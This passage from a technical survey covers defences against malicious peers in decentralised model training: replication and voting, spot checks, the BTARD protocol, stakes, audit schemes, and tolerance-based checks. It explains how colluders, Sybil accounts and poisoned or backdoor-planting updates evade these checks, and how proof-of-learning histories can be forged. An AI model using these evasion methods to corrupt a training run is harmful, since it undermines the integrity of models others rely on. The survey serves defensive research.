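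In the main tests, five of 45 machines were bad and the groups had three members, so every machine did three times the usual work. When groups are drawn at random, bad machines hold the majority in an average of 0.43 of the 15 groups, which gives them 2.9% of the votes although they are 11.1% of the machines. The attackers used the small-shift method of Baruch and colleagues, but even a tiny shift makes a copy differ from the honest ones in a vote. On CIFAR-10, voting before taking the median raised accuracy from 43.7% to 86.2%, and voting before applying Bulyan raised it from 42.6% to 76.8%.

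For larger groups, Rajput and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad votes falls exponentially as the groups grow, but the proof holds only if fewer than one machine in 40 is bad. If at most one in 80 is bad, groups of $3 + 2\log_2 q$ machines reduce the expected number of bad votes to one or less, where $q$ is the number of bad machines. With 16 bad machines among 1,280, this means 11 copies of each computation, while DRACO would need 33.

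The proof also relies on chance to spread the bad machines across the groups. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker who knows which machines get which work and can choose which ones to control. This attacker needs only two machines to corrupt the result of a group of three, so with 15 machines in five such groups, two machines can corrupt a fifth of the batch.

ByzShield spreads the copies so that any two machines have at most one piece of work in common. For 15 machines, the server cuts the batch into 25 pieces and lays them out in a five-by-five grid. It labels the cells with the numbers 0 to 4, using each number once in every row and column, which makes the grid a Latin square. The first machine gets the five pieces labelled 0, the second those labelled 1, and so on. Two more Latin squares assign the same pieces to the other ten machines, giving three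 copies of each. The squares are chosen so that two machines from different squares share exactly one piece, and two from the same square share none. A pair of colluders can therefore outvote the honest machine on at most one of the 25 pieces.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy searched every possible choice of bad machines and found the worst case for each number:

| Bad machines out of 15 | Results corrupted, ByzShield | Results corrupted, fixed groups of three | Results corrupted, no copies |
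|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 48% | 60% | 40% |

With six bad machines, both voting schemes do worse than no replication, because an attacker who controls most of the copies also cancels the honest minority's work.

In ByzShield's main training tests, 25 machines trained a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each piece of work went to five machines, and the server took the median of the votes. Against the small-shift attack, with three or five bad machines, ByzShield's average accuracy was at least 20% better than that of DETOX or the median alone. With nine bad machines sending reversed gradients, DETOX stayed at 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, while ByzShield reached a fairly high accuracy.

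ByzShield's better assignment made training slower. One full run took 10.81 hours with ByzShield, 4 hours with DETOX and 3.14 hours with the median alone. A ByzShield machine sends a separate gradient for each of its five pieces, while a DETOX machine sends one. On home internet connections, the extra uploads could be a bigger obstacle than the extra computation.

These schemes discard bad results, but a server can also use the overlaps to find out who sent them. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, create one piece of work for every possible group of, say, three machines, so that each machine shares work with every other. If at most $q$ machines are bad, an honest one can disagree with no more than $q$ others, so any machine that disagrees with more must be bad. The number of groups grows quickly. With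 45 machines there are 14,190 groups of three, so every batch would need at least that many examples. They also offer a version with fewer groups, which shuffles the machines at every step. This version found all the attackers within about five steps when they were chosen at random and had limited ability to collude.

### Collusion, fake accounts and predictable groups

The colluders in the arithmetic above always lie, so they often disagree with honest peers, which exposes them. *SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024) describes more careful colluders, who lie only when they hold a majority of the copies. If they hold two of three copies, the honest peer appears to be wrong, and a network that punishes the minority would take the honest peer's stake and pay the liars. Keeping the group members secret from one another doesn't prevent this, since the colluders can compare their tasks in private.

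Esmaeili and Mtibaa try to catch such colluders by sending an old task to new workers. If two or more of them agree on an answer that differs from the accepted one, the client concludes that some workers are colluding. It then records how often each pair of workers agrees, divides the workers into two camps, and looks for tasks that members of both camps answered the same way. An honest worker gave that answer, so it should be right, and the client can use the task to test the other workers. Esmaeili and Mtibaa report that the method can identify colluders even when 90% of the workers collude, provided that at least two are honest.

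Reusing old tasks as tests would be harder in training, where the model changes every round. An old task would come with old parameters, so peers would recognise it as a test and answer honestly. Even if the tasks didn't change, colluders could spot repeats by keeping a shared list of every task they had seen.

*Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) describes a five-round scheme that tolerates up to 10% colluding participants but requires 12 copies of each task. According to the paper, 10% is ten times the level in SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. A network that pays its peers gives them more reason to cheat, so its organisers can't assume that only 1% will. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) reports that the kind of replication BOINC uses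 cannot guarantee correct answers if workers collude, but occasional checks by the organiser can still deter selfish workers.

Sybil identities make collusion easier because each account gets its own vote. If 900 honest peers share a network with 100 accounts run by one attacker, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the attacker opens another 500 accounts, its share rises to 40% and the failure rate rises to 35%. The attacker can compute one answer, or make one up, and submit it from every account, so the accounts don't need separate computers. BOINC's adaptive replication offers some protection because every new account starts without a record, but the attacker can build up good records by working honestly for a while. Requiring a stake for each account at least makes a large share expensive.

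Predictable assignment lets an attacker do more damage with the same number of accounts. If an open network used fixed groups of three, an attacker could keep opening and closing accounts until two landed in the same group, and would then control that group's vote for the rest of the run. Drawing new groups every round, after everyone has joined, prevents this as long as the draw is as unpredictable as the one in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol.

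Random assignment can still give bad machines a majority in some group. With five bad machines out of 45, about 60% of draws avoid this. In DETOX, the draw lasts for the entire run, so a group with a bad majority stays corrupt throughout. If the server redraws the groups every round, at least one vote can go wrong in about 40% of rounds, so the server still needs a robust rule after the vote. Random assignment also doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the accounts.

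### The cost of repeating everything

If every task had gone to three machines, the 330 machines that contributed to the Agora run would have done the work of 110. Volunteers in a BOINC project donate the extra computation, but a network that pays its peers has to pay for each copy. Results from honest contributors would also have to match, which is difficult when the contributors have different graphics cards.

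Neither of the open language model runs described earlier used full replication. In Agora, each piece of text passed through only one peer per stage. Gauntlet allows peers to change the training recipe, so their updates need not match. Another large language model run of 2025 or 2026 may have repeated all of its work, but the extra computation gives organisers a strong reason not to.

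## How many random re-checks are enough, and what do they cost?

Repeating every computation is too expensive for most training runs, but a validator can repeat a small random part. This spot check works only if peers commit to their results first and cannot predict which ones the validator will pick. The added computation is roughly the share of the work that the validator repeats, and the right model copy and data must also be sent to the validator.

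Suppose a validator checks each item with probability $p$ and always recognises a wrong result. One wrong item escapes with probability $1-p$. If a peer cheats on $k$ items and the validator decides about each one independently, all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching the peer at least once is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Share of work checked | 1 wrong item | 10 wrong items | 100 wrong items | 300 wrong items |
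|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching a cheating peer depends on the re-check rate $p$ and the number of wrong steps, not on the length of the run. At a re-check rate of 1%, a peer with 300 wrong steps has a 5% chance of escaping, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million. In general, a validator has about a 95% chance of catching a peer with $3/p$ wrong steps. A peer that cheats only once escapes with probability $1-p$, so catching it reliably requires checking nearly every step.

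If a validator re-checks each result with probability $p$, a persistent cheat gets an average of $(1-p)/p$ wrong results accepted before the validator finds one. That is 99 wrong results at a re-check rate of 1% and nine at 10%.

### Spot checks in volunteer computing

*Volunteer Computing* (Sarmenta, 2001) presented spot-checking as a new way to protect a project from malicious volunteers. The server rechecks each result with probability $q$. When it finds a wrong result, it discards everything that worker has submitted, gives the tasks to others and blacklists the worker if it can. Spot-checking makes the computation take $1/(1-q)$ times as long, which is about 11% longer when $q$ is 10%. Sending every task to two computers makes it take at least twice as long.

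A saboteur has to decide how often to lie. One who always lies won't last long, and one who seldom lies does little harm. If the saboteur does $n$ tasks and lies on a fraction $s$ of them, it survives with probability of about $e^{-qsn}$. The harm is proportional to $s\,e^{-qsn}$, which is largest at $s = 1/(qn)$, where it equals $1/(qne)$. If a fraction $f$ of the workers are saboteurs, the share of wrong results that the server ends up accepting is at most about

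$$\frac{1}{qne}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}$$

Sarmenta gives this bound in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. With 10% saboteurs, a 10% check rate and 50 tasks per worker, the expected share of accepted results that are wrong is at most 0.8%, and a saboteur does best by falsifying one result in five. In the earlier voting example, with 10% of workers colluding, 2.8% of accepted results were wrong, even though each task was run 2.18 times on average.

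Voting works better than spot checks when a project needs a very low error rate, because the error rate under voting falls exponentially with the number of copies, while the bound for spot checks falls only in proportion to the work each worker does. Sarmenta found spot checks the better choice when the target error rate was around 1% and more than about 5% of workers were saboteurs.

He also combined the two methods. The server estimates the probability that a result is correct from the number of workers who agree on it and the number of spot checks those workers have passed. It sends out more copies of the task until the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. In simulations with 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, this reduced the error rate to one in a million at about three times the original computing time. By extrapolation, majority voting alone would have needed more than 32 times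 the original computing time.

These results depend heavily on the blacklist. If a saboteur can do $l$ tasks, leave and return under a new name, the bound becomes $f/(ql)$. With the same 10% rates and ten tasks per name, the bound is 10%, the same as without any checks.

A volunteer computing project can throw out a cheat's past results because its tasks are independent. In training, though, every later step builds on the bad update. If a validator finds the cheat 50 steps later, the network has to roll back those steps unless it had already limited the harm each bad update could do, which is the approach Gorbunov and colleagues chose.

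### Clipping, checks and bans in one protocol

Their protocol is BTARD, short for Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce. All-reduce is the usual name for an operation in which machines average their vectors among themselves. One step goes as follows:

1. Each peer computes its assigned gradient, cuts it into one slice per peer and broadcasts a hash of each slice.
2. Each peer collects everybody's version of one slice, compares them with the hashes, combines them with CenteredClip and commits to the result.
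3. A shared random draw picks the validators and one target for each.
4. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing one of its own for the next step. It also recomputes the inner products that the target broadcast to test the aggregators, because malicious peers could misreport these to cover for a false average.
5. If something doesn't match, the validator accuses the target, and the other peers ban whichever of the two was wrong.

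A peer that could steer the draw could avoid ever being checked by an honest validator. To prevent this, each peer picks a random string and broadcasts a hash of it. Once all the hashes are in, the peers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, so one honest peer's string is enough to make the outcome unpredictable. If a peer waits for the others' strings, dislikes the outcome and refuses to reveal its own, the others ban it and draw again.

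Each accusation stops the whole network while it repeats one peer's work, but it also removes a malicious peer, so the number of accusations is limited. For longer computations, *dispute games* require less repeated work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how the two parties use a binary search to find the step where their results diverged.

Some offences leave no public evidence. For example, if a peer fails to send a slice to another peer, only the intended recipient can detect it. BTARD therefore lets any peer remove any other without proof, but the peer that does so is removed too. Malicious peers gain nothing by using this rule against honest ones as long as they are a minority. If there are seven malicious peers among 16 and one uses the rule to remove an honest peer, six remain among 14, and their share falls from 44% to 43%.

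With a clipping radius of $\tau$, $b$ malicious peers out of $n$ can use false gradients to shift the combined result by at most $\tau b/n$ in one step. The spot checks limit how many steps they can do this for.

Suppose there are 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and the draw picks two validators each step. The chance that somebody checks a particular attacker is 2/16. Malicious validators approve each other's work without looking, so only the 9/16 of validators who are honest will report it. The chance of detection in a single step is

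$$\frac{2}{16}\times\frac{9}{16} \approx 7\%$$

If each step has a 7% chance of exposing an attacker, the chance of catching one within 50 steps is $1-0.93^{50}$, or about 97%. An attacker lasts about 14 steps on average. Using two validators for these checks takes up an eighth of the computing that would otherwise go into training.

### Tests with nearly half the peers malicious

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this with 16 peers training a CIFAR-10 image classifier that normally reached 93.5% accuracy. Seven peers worked honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The six attacks tested included reversed gradients made 1,000 times larger, swapped labels, gradients from 1,000 steps earlier and the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues.

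The honest peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, as expected. Even with a single validator per step, each attacker has a 3.5% chance of being detected at each step, so the chance that all seven are gone after 150 steps is about 97%.

One validator was enough to protect the model from five of the attacks when the clipping was strong. The small-shift attack required two validators. The other defences in the comparison, including CenteredClip on a trusted server without spot checks, failed against most of the attacks. When nobody attacked, BTARD's final accuracy was at most 0.6% below that of plain averaging.

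Attacking less often didn't help the attackers much. In one experiment, the seven peers sent false gradients only every tenth step. They stayed in the run about ten times as long, but the model had time to recover between attacks, and one validator was enough at either clipping strength. Starting the attack at step 10,000, closer to the end of training, also made no significant difference.

The researchers then pretrained ALBERT-large, a language model that reuses the same weights in all its layers and so has fairly small updates. They again used 16 machines, seven of them malicious, and one validator. The attacks sometimes raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted. Clipping made each step less than 4% longer, even during an attack. The additional messages did not grow with the size of the model.

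In a larger run, 31 of 64 machines were malicious and the draw picked four validators per step, which kept the share of checked work at one in 16. The honest machines banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150. The researchers tried two attacks at this size, once each.

These are good results for a network in which nearly half the peers are hostile, but the language model tests left out the small-shift attack, which had required a second validator. That attack requires the attackers to run an extra round of averaging among themselves at every step, which is hard to do efficiently across real machines, though a well-equipped attacker might manage it. The machines in the tests also all had the same type of graphics card, so honest hashes could be expected to match, and the model was tiny by current standards.

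Recomputation caught the peers that swapped labels, but it would have missed labels swapped in the public dataset. A check that takes dozens of steps to find the culprit may also be too slow for a pipeline, where a wrong activation reaches the next peer immediately. A later section discusses this objection.

### Admitting newcomers

BTARD as described so far starts with a fixed list of peers and can only remove them. An open network also has to admit new peers, and a banned attacker can return as one, so Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients on its assigned batches and publishes the hashes, but the other peers leave its gradients out of the average and use them only to test it. It can't aggregate slices or serve as a validator. After $T$ of its gradients have passed random checks, with no gap in its record, it becomes a full member. A missing or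 wrong hash gets it banned, during probation or later.

Requiring each account to pass $T$ checks before it is trusted ties influence to computing power instead of the number of accounts. If an attacker splits one graphics card between two accounts, and each does honest work half the time and posts made-up hashes the other half, each account has a $0.5^T$ chance of passing all $T$ checks. With $T=10$, the attacker gets 0.002 trusted accounts on average, compared with one if it had used the whole card for a single account.

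Probation also delays an attacker's return after a ban. With 16 peers, two checks a step and 9/16 of validators honest, a peer needs about 142 steps to collect ten approvals from honest validators. $T$ should be large enough for the model to recover from an attack and make some progress before the attacker returns. In the experiments with nearly half the peers malicious, a probation of 10% of total training time was more than three times the longest recovery. With about a fifth malicious, 1% was enough.

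A patient attacker can still serve probation, attack, accept the ban and start over for as long as the run lasts. Malicious validators can also approve each other without computing anything and use the time they save to run extra accounts. The attackers' share of the computing power therefore has to stay somewhat below one half, and anyone who can rent more than that can take over the network. To keep newcomers from overwhelming the validators, the rule allows at most one peer on probation for every two trusted ones, and the rest wait in a queue. Honest newcomers lose work too, because the model never uses the gradients they compute during probation. The researchers call the rule a heuristic, and their proofs that training converges don't cover it.

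### Stakes and deterrence

A network can also charge cheats in money. Suppose a peer gains $g$ by cheating on one item, for instance the electricity and rental it saves by making up a gradient. If a validator checks the item, the peer gets nothing for it and loses its stake $S$. The network deters cheating if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

$$pS > (1-p)g$$

or, put differently, $p > g/(S+g)$. With a stake of 50 times the gain, $p$ must exceed 1/51, or about 2%. A stake equal to the gain would require checking half of all the work, while a stake of 1,000 times the gain would require only 0.1%.

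So a large stake saves a lot of checking, but it also keeps out people who have a good graphics card and no money to lock up. EXO Labs' *Edge-Verified Machine Learning*, a blog post introducing the company's own alternative, makes this objection to proof of sampling, a scheme based on random checks and stakes. An honest peer with a faulty chip could also lose its stake, so a larger stake gives honest people more reason to stay away.

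The condition also assumes that a peer risks a separate loss each time it cheats. Suppose the peer can submit 100 made-up gradients before the network acts on any check. With $p$ at 2%, a validator finds at least one of them 87% of the time, but the peer loses only one stake. If the network has already paid for the other gradients, the peer gains about $98g$ on average and loses about $43g$, so it profits from cheating. If the network withholds all payment until the checks are complete, the peer instead loses about $30g$ on average.

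None of this deters an attacker who isn't motivated by the payment. For someone planting a backdoor, $g$ is whatever the backdoor is worth to them, which the network cannot measure. With a stake of $1,000 and a 2% check rate, one poisoned update costs the attacker an average of $20 in lost stakes, which a competitor who wants the run to fail might consider cheap.

At this check rate, the chance of catching such an attacker depends on how many updates the attack requires. An attack that needs only one update succeeds 98% of the time, whatever the stake. If it needs 200, a validator will catch the attacker about 98% of the time, though perhaps only after many of the updates are in the model. Clipping can therefore protect the model more than a higher stake can, if it makes a single update too weak to matter.

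### Why validators stop checking

Validators need a reason to do their work, too. Let $c$ be the cost of one check, $R$ the reward for finding a cheat, and $x$ the share of items that are wrong. A check brings in $xR$ on average, so it pays only if

$$xR > c$$

If a check costs $1 and the reward for finding a wrong item is $50, at least one item in 50 has to be wrong for checking to break even. When stakes deter almost everyone from cheating, a validator makes more money by approving everything without checking. Once enough validators do this, cheating becomes profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

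If everyone involved cares only about money, the rate of cheating should settle at around $x = c/R$. If the validator who catches a cheat receives the whole stake of $50g$, and a check costs about as much as the cheat saves by skipping the work, about 2% of the items will be wrong. That might be tolerable in a search through radio signals, but in a training run, 2% of updates made up or worse could do real damage.

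A higher reward lowers this share but can't bring it to zero. EXO Labs argue that raising the reward solves the problem only if it is high enough for several validators to redo every computation, which is the repeated work that spot checks were supposed to avoid.

An organiser could plant wrong results and pay whoever finds them. This keeps $x$ above zero even when every peer is honest. With the numbers above, more than 2% of the checked items would have to be fakes, and the organiser would pay out at least as much in rewards as the checks cost. The fakes must also look like ordinary work, and the organiser has to keep them out of the model.

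Another option is to make validators show that they did the computation. In BTARD's probation scheme, a validator adds the hash it recalculated to its own public record. But the target has already broadcast the same hash, so a lazy validator can copy it. A network could prevent this by keeping the target's hash secret until the validator has committed to an answer, though two colluders could still share the hash in private.

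Gorbunov and colleagues avoid the dilemma by assuming that honest peers follow the protocol whether or not it pays. This is reasonable for volunteers who want the model, but less so for strangers who joined to earn tokens. An organiser can also employ the validators and pay them by the hour, but then everyone has to trust the organiser.

### Audits designed in 2025 and 2026

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) describes a blockchain on which participants train models and back the results with their stakes. The paper presents a design with cost estimates and does not report a training run. A random draw weighted by stake selects one participant, the miner, who trains a model until its loss has fallen by a set amount. The miner then publishes a compressed copy, with each parameter rounded from 32 bits to 4. Verifiers test whether this copy has a lower loss than the previous one on a small random sample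 of data.

The miner also commits to the full model with a Merkle tree, which hashes a large file in pieces and then hashes the hashes together until only one, the root, is left. Anyone who has the root can verify one piece without seeing the others. Several hours after the commitment, a random draw picks a piece, the miner reveals it, and the verifiers compare it with the compressed copy. If holders of two thirds of the stake approve, the network accepts the update. Otherwise the miner loses part of its stake.

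The spot check in *PoGO* is weak. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one of Orlicki's examples, takes up 700 GB at full precision, or 70,000 pieces of 10 MB. If a miner tampers with one piece, a single random draw has a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding it. Orlicki acknowledges that checking one piece is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery unless the miner cheats across many parameters, and suggests drawing several. Changes smaller than the rounding error would pass however many pieces are drawn. The verifiers also never repeat the training, so the scheme supports the claim that the update helps, but not that the miner computed it as prescribed.

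Orlicki estimates that verification could take 10 to 100 times less computation than training. That estimate is for one verifier, but in *PoGO* every miner who wasn't selected becomes a verifier. If each of 500 verifiers uses 1% of the computation that training took, together they use five times as much as the miner. Verifiers share part of the reward if they vote on time, but they can do that by approving the model without testing it.

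Designs that repeat the training need saved states to start from. To replay step 5,037, an auditor needs the parameters and optimizer state from just before it, but saving those at every step takes too much storage for a large model. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning by an outside provider, saves them every $g$ steps. After the provider has sealed its records, the auditor picks some steps at random and replays each one from the last checkpoint before it. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking one step requires replaying 50.5 steps on average. More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation but take up more storage.

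The tested version of *ReplayAudit* follows this sequence of sealing, sampling and replaying, so its cost measurements are real. However, it draws its random numbers locally. Someone who distrusts the auditor's draw would need the numbers to come from a public source that neither side controls, which the researchers had not built in. The tested version also lacks the planned proofs that each batch came from the agreed dataset.

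*OVIG* (2026) samples whole intervals between checkpoints, so auditors don't have to replay extra steps just to reach the one they want to check. A committee replays each selected interval and votes. Suppose a run has 100 intervals and the protocol randomly selects five. The chance of selecting at least one interval where the provider cheated is 84% if they cheated in 30 intervals and 5% if they cheated in one. If three committee members each replay all five selected intervals, the audit takes 15% as much computation as the original training.

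The seed for the draw in *OVIG* is a hash of the provider's commitments and a random value that appears only after those commitments are made. Without that value, a provider could make trivial changes to its final model and recompute the hash until the draw missed the bad intervals.

Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026) propose probabilistic audits specifically for decentralised training. Liu and Sharma, who designed a competing system called Training Witnesses, describe the method as saving the full training state and replaying randomly chosen steps, which they say places a heavy burden on both trainer and verifier. In their own comparison on a 100-million-parameter model, Training Witnesses was much faster than a version of this method.

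Training Witnesses records a small fingerprint of the parameters at every step and replays a random 1% of steps during training, so it doesn't need to store a long series of full checkpoints. On a two-billion-parameter model split across two graphics cards, this slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. In separate tests, Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed training text without declaring it. The system detected nearly all of these changes when they involved as much text as earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, and detection rates closely matched the theory.

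The test attacks were spread evenly over the run, which favours random checks. An attacker who packed the undeclared text into a single step would have a 99% chance of avoiding the replay, although one step might not be enough to plant anything lasting. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, but in an open network the trainer is a stranger who can spend months trying.

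## How can results be compared when honest machines get different numbers?

Majority votes and hash comparisons require honest machines to produce identical results, but two different graphics cards usually give slightly different results, even with the same model, data and random seed. Requiring an exact match would therefore get honest peers banned, and accepting similar results requires a limit on how much they can differ.

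### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractions with a limited number of binary digits and round after every operation. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The results differ because the rounding happens at different points.

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where every output is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics card divides such a sum among many threads running at once, then adds their partial sums. How it divides the work depends on the number and size of its computing units, so a different card may add the same products in a different order. A new library version can also change the order if it includes a faster kernel (the program that carries out an operation on the card). Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that the arrangement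 of data in memory can make a difference even on a single device.

This doesn't mean that one of the cards is wrong. *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for training neural networks, compares the worst-case rounding errors of two ways to add $K$ numbers:

$$\text{one after another: } (K-1)\,u\sum|x_i| \qquad\qquad \text{in pairs: } \lceil \log_2 K \rceil\,u\sum|x_i|$$

Here $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 4,096 numbers, the factor multiplying $u$ in the error bound is 4,095 for sequential addition and 12 for addition in pairs, which parallel hardware can do. The pairwise bound is much smaller, but the result may still differ from the sequential one.

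Different cards can also generate different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that five types of card produced the same numbers only if the program requested no more than 40,960 at a time. Beyond that, an older card began to deviate from the others. The researchers avoided this by generating the numbers in smaller blocks.

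### How tiny differences grow

Later rounding can make a negligible difference much larger. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, add 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in two different orders, and the 32-bit results differ only in the last binary digit, by about 0.000002. One result lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers and the other lies just above, so rounding to 16 bits turns them into 23.375 and 23.391, which makes the gap about 8,000 times larger.

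Training also carries differences from one step to the next. A slightly different gradient produces slightly different parameters, which are then used to compute the next gradient. If each step widened the gap by 1%, a difference of one ten-millionth would grow to about 0.002 in 1,000 steps.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on three types of NVIDIA card, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The weights drifted further apart as training went on. The finished models had similar accuracies, between 89.9% and 90.7%, but could make quite different predictions for the same image. The average distance between two sets of weights was only 1.1 for different cards, compared with 133 when the training data was shuffled into different orders.

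Repeated runs on the same type of card gave identical results, so a network could send each check to a validator with the same card and software as the peer. This is easy if many participants own that card. But a peer with a rare card may have no matching validator, and an attacker who registers several machines with the same rare card could end up checking its own work.

### Accepting results within a tolerance

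A network can instead accept two results if they are close enough. Hashes can't show how close two results are, so peers must also send the validator the actual numbers, which may take up gigabytes.

Voting also becomes harder. Suppose three peers report 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, and the tolerance is 0.1. The middle result matches each of the other two, but those two don't match each other, so the network needs an extra rule to decide which results form the majority.

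Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, applied a tolerance to training. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it, and a developer to be able to check work done by untrusted machines. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and compares its own result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the trainer's next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if

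$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Each replay starts from the trainer's own weights, so rounding differences accumulate over only $k$ steps instead of the entire run. The verifier must also check the starting point, because a thief could otherwise present a stolen model as a lucky random initialization. It tests whether the initial weights fit the claimed random distribution, or asks for a separate proof if training started from an existing model.

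To save work, the verifier replays only the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Honest training normally changes the weights only slightly at each step, so Jia and colleagues expected a large jump to reveal a forger. Suppose a run has 100 epochs of 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Checking one segment per epoch means repeating 10,000 of the 100,000 steps, or 10%. The trainer has to store 1,000 checkpoints, which take up about 4 TB for a billion-parameter model at 32 bits per parameter.

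The tolerance $\delta$ has to be large enough to allow for differences between honest machines after $k$ steps, so saving fewer checkpoints usually requires a larger $\delta$. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a blog post by the same group, describes setting $\delta$ to about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently with the same settings.

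### Why forgers could pass

The security argument was that a thief with only the final weights would need to run gradient descent backwards to recover a valid training history, and that this takes at least as much work as training. But the thief only needs a forged history that passes the checks.

Suppose a thief picks random starting weights and draws a straight line from them to the stolen model. The thief records checkpoints along the line, spaced slightly less than $\delta$ apart, and claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights barely move, so the result is within $\delta$ of the next checkpoint. If the line is as long as the typical distance between two trained models and $\delta$ is a hundredth of that distance, the thief needs just over 100 checkpoints and no training.

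A verifier can reject an implausibly low learning rate. The forger might then look for training examples whose gradients point towards the stolen model. Jia and colleagues require a hash of the data so that nobody can make up such examples after the verifier asks for the data, but a forger can prepare them before publishing the hash. A forger who knows that the verifier checks only the segments with the largest changes can also train those segments honestly and fake the rest.

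According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues showed that false proofs can take little effort to produce. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include several of the method's original designers, conclude in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody can make the verification provably robust without a better understanding of how optimization works in deep learning.

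An open network can prescribe the starting weights, data and learning rate, which someone investigating a stolen model cannot do. A peer would then have none of the choices the forger had in the example. The peer could still make any change small enough to stay within the tolerance, and might repeat it every round.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with a test of whether each checkpoint had temporarily memorised the examples it had just trained on. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the test resists several known attacks, but object that models may not always memorise recent data. *TAO* (2025) narrows the tolerance by checking individual operations, such as a single matrix multiplication. This leaves less room for cheating than a tolerance that allows for differences built up over hundreds of training steps. The method combines theoretical rounding limits with error percentiles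 measured in practice, and lets participants keep their usual kernels. A later section describes TOPLOC, which uses a tolerance to check generated answers.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG*, whose random audits the previous section described, replaces the single distance with a parameter-by-parameter comparison of gradients. After replaying an interval, the verifier computes one gradient at its own final weights and another at the weights the provider claims, using the same batch of data. It then calculates the absolute and relative difference between the two gradients for each parameter.

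The verifier sorts these differences and computes 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. Each percentile must be below its own limit, for both absolute and relative differences. This makes it harder to hide a large change among many small ones. If a million values each differ by 0.001, the overall distance is 1. An attacker who matches all but one value exactly could change the last by 1, a thousand times the honest difference, without increasing the overall distance. The 100th percentile, which is the largest difference, would reveal the change.

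Gradients also show whether a change in the weights matters to the loss. For a small shift $s$ in the weights, the gradient changes by about

$$\nabla L(W+s)-\nabla L(W) \approx Hs$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around $W$. Where the curve is steep, a small shift causes a large difference in the gradient. The drawback is that a shift may go unnoticed if it barely affects the loss on the test batch, even if it changes the model's behaviour on other inputs.

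To set the limits on acceptable differences, an organiser runs a short stretch of honest training on several types of hardware and records the largest difference for each parameter. It then computes percentiles of these differences and multiplies them by a safety factor of three. The experiments used nine NVIDIA cards, including the consumer RTX 4090 and 5090, and one AMD card. They covered the language model Qwen3-4B, the text classifier BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

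Without the safety factor, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps in any test. Further tests used limits from one setup to check another, this time with the safety factor. Changing the type of card caused no false rejections, but limits set on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals from a general instruction dataset. This 1.1% was the highest rate from a change of dataset. If an audit sampled 25 intervals and failed a provider for a single rejection, that rate would fail an honest provider about 24% of the time. An open network would therefore need to recalibrate the limits when it changes its data, or give a rejected provider a second check before taking its stake.

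*OVIG* detected every instance of four ordinary kinds of cheating in the intervals it replayed: skipping a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, altering the input data, and computing in 16 bits while claiming 32. The resulting differences averaged at least 700 times the limits, so these cheats were easy to distinguish from rounding errors.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the limits. It added a second gradient that pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers, and made this addition as strong as the check allowed. For each model, the attack targeted 100 correct predictions that were already close to flipping. Without a check, it flipped 86% of them on Qwen3-4B. Under *OVIG* it flipped none, but it succeeded against their version of proof-of-learning, which compares the overall distance between weights:

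| Steps per interval | Flipped on BERT-large, distance check | Flipped on Qwen3-4B, distance check | Flipped on ResNet-152, distance check | Flipped on any of the three, *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
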